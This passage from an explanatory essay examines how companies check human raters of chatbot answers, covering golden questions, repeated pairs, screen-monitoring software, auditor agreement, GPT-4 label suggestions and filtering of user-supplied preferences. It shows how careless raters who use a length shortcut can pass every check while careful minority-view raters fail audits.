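The gap between good and poor raters was only about 4 points wider on the realistic questions, which is less than a third of one question out of seven. With 45 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

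The explicit checks may also have marked some careful raters as careless. One check, as printed in the paper, includes an instruction to select an answer about humiliating a former partner online, although the raters' task was to choose the safer answer. A rater who chose the safer answer instead would have failed the check.

All nine pairs had fairly clear answers, so the experiment can't show how well golden questions predict a rater's judgement on contested pairs. The paper lists two similar histories of the bed among the pairs that would make poor golden questions. The marriage question would also make a poor one. A rater could therefore pass every golden question by spotting obvious dangers, then choose the longer answer on hard pairs.

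Using a reward model to select the questions adds another risk. If the model overrates long answers, the pairs with the largest score gaps may include some where the longer answer scores higher but is worse. Raters who shared this bias would then pass, while careful raters would fail. The researchers suggest having human experts filter the model's selection, which should remove the worst mistakes.

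### Watching the screen

Mercor requires contractors to use Insightful, a program that logs their hours, takes a few screenshots an hour and records signs of activity while the timer runs. Mercor uses it to confirm that the hours are real and that the person it hired did the work. Since July 2026 it has also blocked sign-ins through VPNs, which hide where someone is connecting from. A contractor who breaks the rules can lose pay, a place on the project or access to the platform.

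Insightful claims that it saves Mercor up to $9 million a week in payments for work that nobody did. This is a marketing claim, and the figure is hard to believe. Mercor has said it pays its contractors $4 million a day, or $28 million a week, so the savings would be about a third of that if both figures cover the same period.

Clients may also run their own monitoring. Arends (2026), in *How AI’s Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, interviewed a Kenyan data worker at Sama, an outsourcing firm that supplied trainers for Meta's AI systems. The worker said that Meta's tracking ran alongside Sama's attendance software and recorded everything from bathroom breaks to daily productivity.

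This kind of software can catch people who pad their hours, share an account or open a chatbot on the monitored computer, but it can't detect whether someone is thinking. The café rater may look idle while he works out the rent on paper, but he looks busy if he scrolls up and down and then picks the longer answer.

Managers' use of time records can also make raters less careful. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer who rated answers for GlobalLogic, told the Guardian that her team leaders at first put quality ahead of quantity, but soon began asking why a task had taken her an hour. Two months later, she said, a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done".

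### A habit that passes the checks

A rater who picks the longer answer whenever she doesn't read carefully never contradicts herself on those pairs. Her match rate on repeated pairs becomes

$$1 - \frac{\eta\,\delta}{2}$$

A rater scores higher when she judges fewer pairs carefully. With δ at 0.1, she repeats her choice on 95% of pairs if she judges all of them carefully, 98.5% if she judges 30% carefully, and 100% if she never reads anything.

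A perfect score could be a warning sign, because a careful rater with δ = 0.1 would repeat all 110 choices only about one time in 280. But the company would have to know δ to use this test, and it might wrongly accuse a rater who has firm opinions or a good memory.

The checks treat different kinds of rater very differently:

| Rater | Audit | Golden questions | Repeated pairs | Activity software |
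| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guesses | Matches half the time | Fails about half | Matches half the time | Passes at a normal pace |
| Picks the longer answer | Depends on the auditor's taste | Passes where the longer answer is right | Matches every time | Passes at a normal pace |
| Copies a chatbot's choices | Depends on the auditor's taste | Passes most | Matches if the chatbot is consistent | Fails if the chatbot is on the monitored screen |
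| Reads carefully but holds a minority view | May match less than half the time | Passes | Matches nearly every time | Passes |

A rater who guesses throughout is unlikely to last long under these checks. Audits may be riskiest for careful raters who disagree with the others, while a rater who follows a popular shortcut could pass every check. This supports the fourth premise, because the checks are best at removing random errors, which averaging would have reduced anyway.

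A company that suspects raters of using a particular shortcut, such as picking the longer answer, can write golden questions in which that answer is plainly wrong. A rater who picks by length will fail all of them. This doesn't help with shortcuts that nobody has thought of, or with close calls, where raters are most likely to need a shortcut.

The company could also check the workforce as a whole by paying a separate group to judge a random sample of pairs slowly, then comparing which kinds of answer each group prefers. If ordinary raters choose the encouraging answer 58% of the time and the slow group chooses it 40% of the time, the company would need about 160 ratings from each group to detect the difference, with the same 5% risk of error each way. This takes far less work than auditing everyone separately and tests for the systematic bias that most affects the model, but it doesn't identify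 the careless raters. The company also has to decide which kinds of answer to compare, and the slow group may have biases of its own.

### Who checks the reviewers

Auditors are raters too, with their own tastes and time limits. Liu and colleagues point out that a company that hires experts to check its raters must also work out how to assess the experts. It could start by having two auditors judge the same pairs without seeing each other's choices. If they agree on 63% of pairs, a rater who also agrees with them on 63% is doing about as well as they are, so a pass mark of 75% would be unfair. But auditors who trained together may share a bias that this comparison won't detect.

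Reviewing can also change the ratings it is meant to check. A meeting to settle differences, like those at GlobalLogic, helps if one rater missed the café's unpaid rent and the other points it out. But according to Casilli's repost, the worker who described bullying in those meetings also said that popularity could take precedence over agreement and objectivity.

After two raters meet to settle a disagreement, their final ratings match even if the raters still disagree. A buyer who calculates agreement from those ratings will therefore overestimate how reliable the raters are. Keeping their first answers would solve this problem and show which raters tend to give way. But a rater who expects to lose the argument may choose her colleague's likely answer from the start, which would make the first answers agree too.

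### Suggestions from a model

A company can also show raters a model's suggestion and ask them to confirm or change it. This differs from raters secretly copying from a chatbot, because the company approves it and every rater sees the same suggestion. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a pre-registered experiment with 410 annotators that tested how much seeing a suggestion changes people's answers.

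In the main task, people read 200 quotes from discussions in New York about health and vaccines during the Covid-19 pandemic, and marked which of 20 themes each quote contained. Five people labelled each quote. Some worked without help, while others saw themes that GPT-4 had suggested. The suggestions appeared as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, or as labels that were already highlighted.

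| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4's themes that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's themes that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions felt more confident. They weren't faster, but their time included answering an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show about the community. Annotators working without help found four quotes about basing vaccine decisions on data, compared with 19 when the suggestions appeared as text.

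Schroeder and colleagues also mixed in questions to test whether annotators understood the task. They chose items on which nearly all of an earlier group had agreed, such as 13 or 14 people out of 15. Annotators failed 11.6% of these checks overall, and the suggestions made no significant difference to the failure rate. The labels had moved a long way towards GPT-4's, but these checks, which had near-certain answers, did not reveal the shift.

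GPT-4's suggestions may have helped people notice themes they would otherwise have missed, and without an answer key nobody can say whether the assisted labels were better. But Schroeder and colleagues show that those labels are a poor test of the model. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the human majority, GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against people who had worked alone and 0.79 against people who had seen its suggestions.

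Finding themes in a quote is a different task from choosing between two chatbot answers, and specialists might resist suggestions more than these annotators did. But if the effect carries over to preference ratings, and a company shows raters the answer its reward model scores highest, their ratings would partly repeat the model's scores. The raters would also agree with each other more, and an auditor who saw the same suggestions would probably agree with them.

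### Checking people who aren't paid

Companies also collect preferences from users, for example when ChatGPT shows someone two answers and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that users often know more about their own questions than a hired rater would. Someone planning a café knows whether she left rent out of her budget by mistake. But users have no contract, and nothing happens to them if they click at random.

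The usual checks don't work well when users rate answers in their own conversations. A company can't easily add golden questions, which have known answers, to a conversation where the user chooses the questions, or expect the user to judge the same answers twice. Having experts review everyone's private questions would be impractical.

Cai and Li propose showing users two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. Suppose users prefer the stronger model's answer 74% of the time when they read carefully and choose at random when they don't. A user who reads a fifth of the pairs carefully would then pick the stronger model's answer about 55% of the time. The company can use each user's past choices to estimate how often she reads carefully, and discard the data from users with the lowest estimates.

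The method needs a separate estimate of μ, the chance that a careful user picks the stronger model, because different combinations of μ and user care can produce the same choices. Users who are always careful when μ is 0.6 pick the stronger model 60% of the time, and so do users who are careful on only 20% of pairs when μ is 1 and choose at random on the rest. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few tens of pairs to estimate μ, so the method would still need a small audit.

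The tests of the method used 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each, with a reward model standing in for attentive people. In the main experiments, training a model on only the 80% of users estimated to be most attentive raised its win rate against the original model by 1 to 6 percentage points compared with training on everyone. When both answers came from the same model, filtering users made no difference to the win rate.

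The method can rank users who differ greatly in care, but it can't measure small differences from so few choices. By the same calculation as for audits, telling a fully attentive user from one who is attentive 80% of the time would take about 950 choices at μ = 0.74. A wider gap between the models makes users easier to tell apart, but Cai and Li found that training worked best with a moderate gap.

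The simulated users either followed the reward model or chose at random, so the tests don't cover users who take shortcuts or have unusual tastes. A real user who prefers the weaker model's plainer style would look inattentive, while one who always clicks the longer answer would look attentive if the stronger model writes longer answers.
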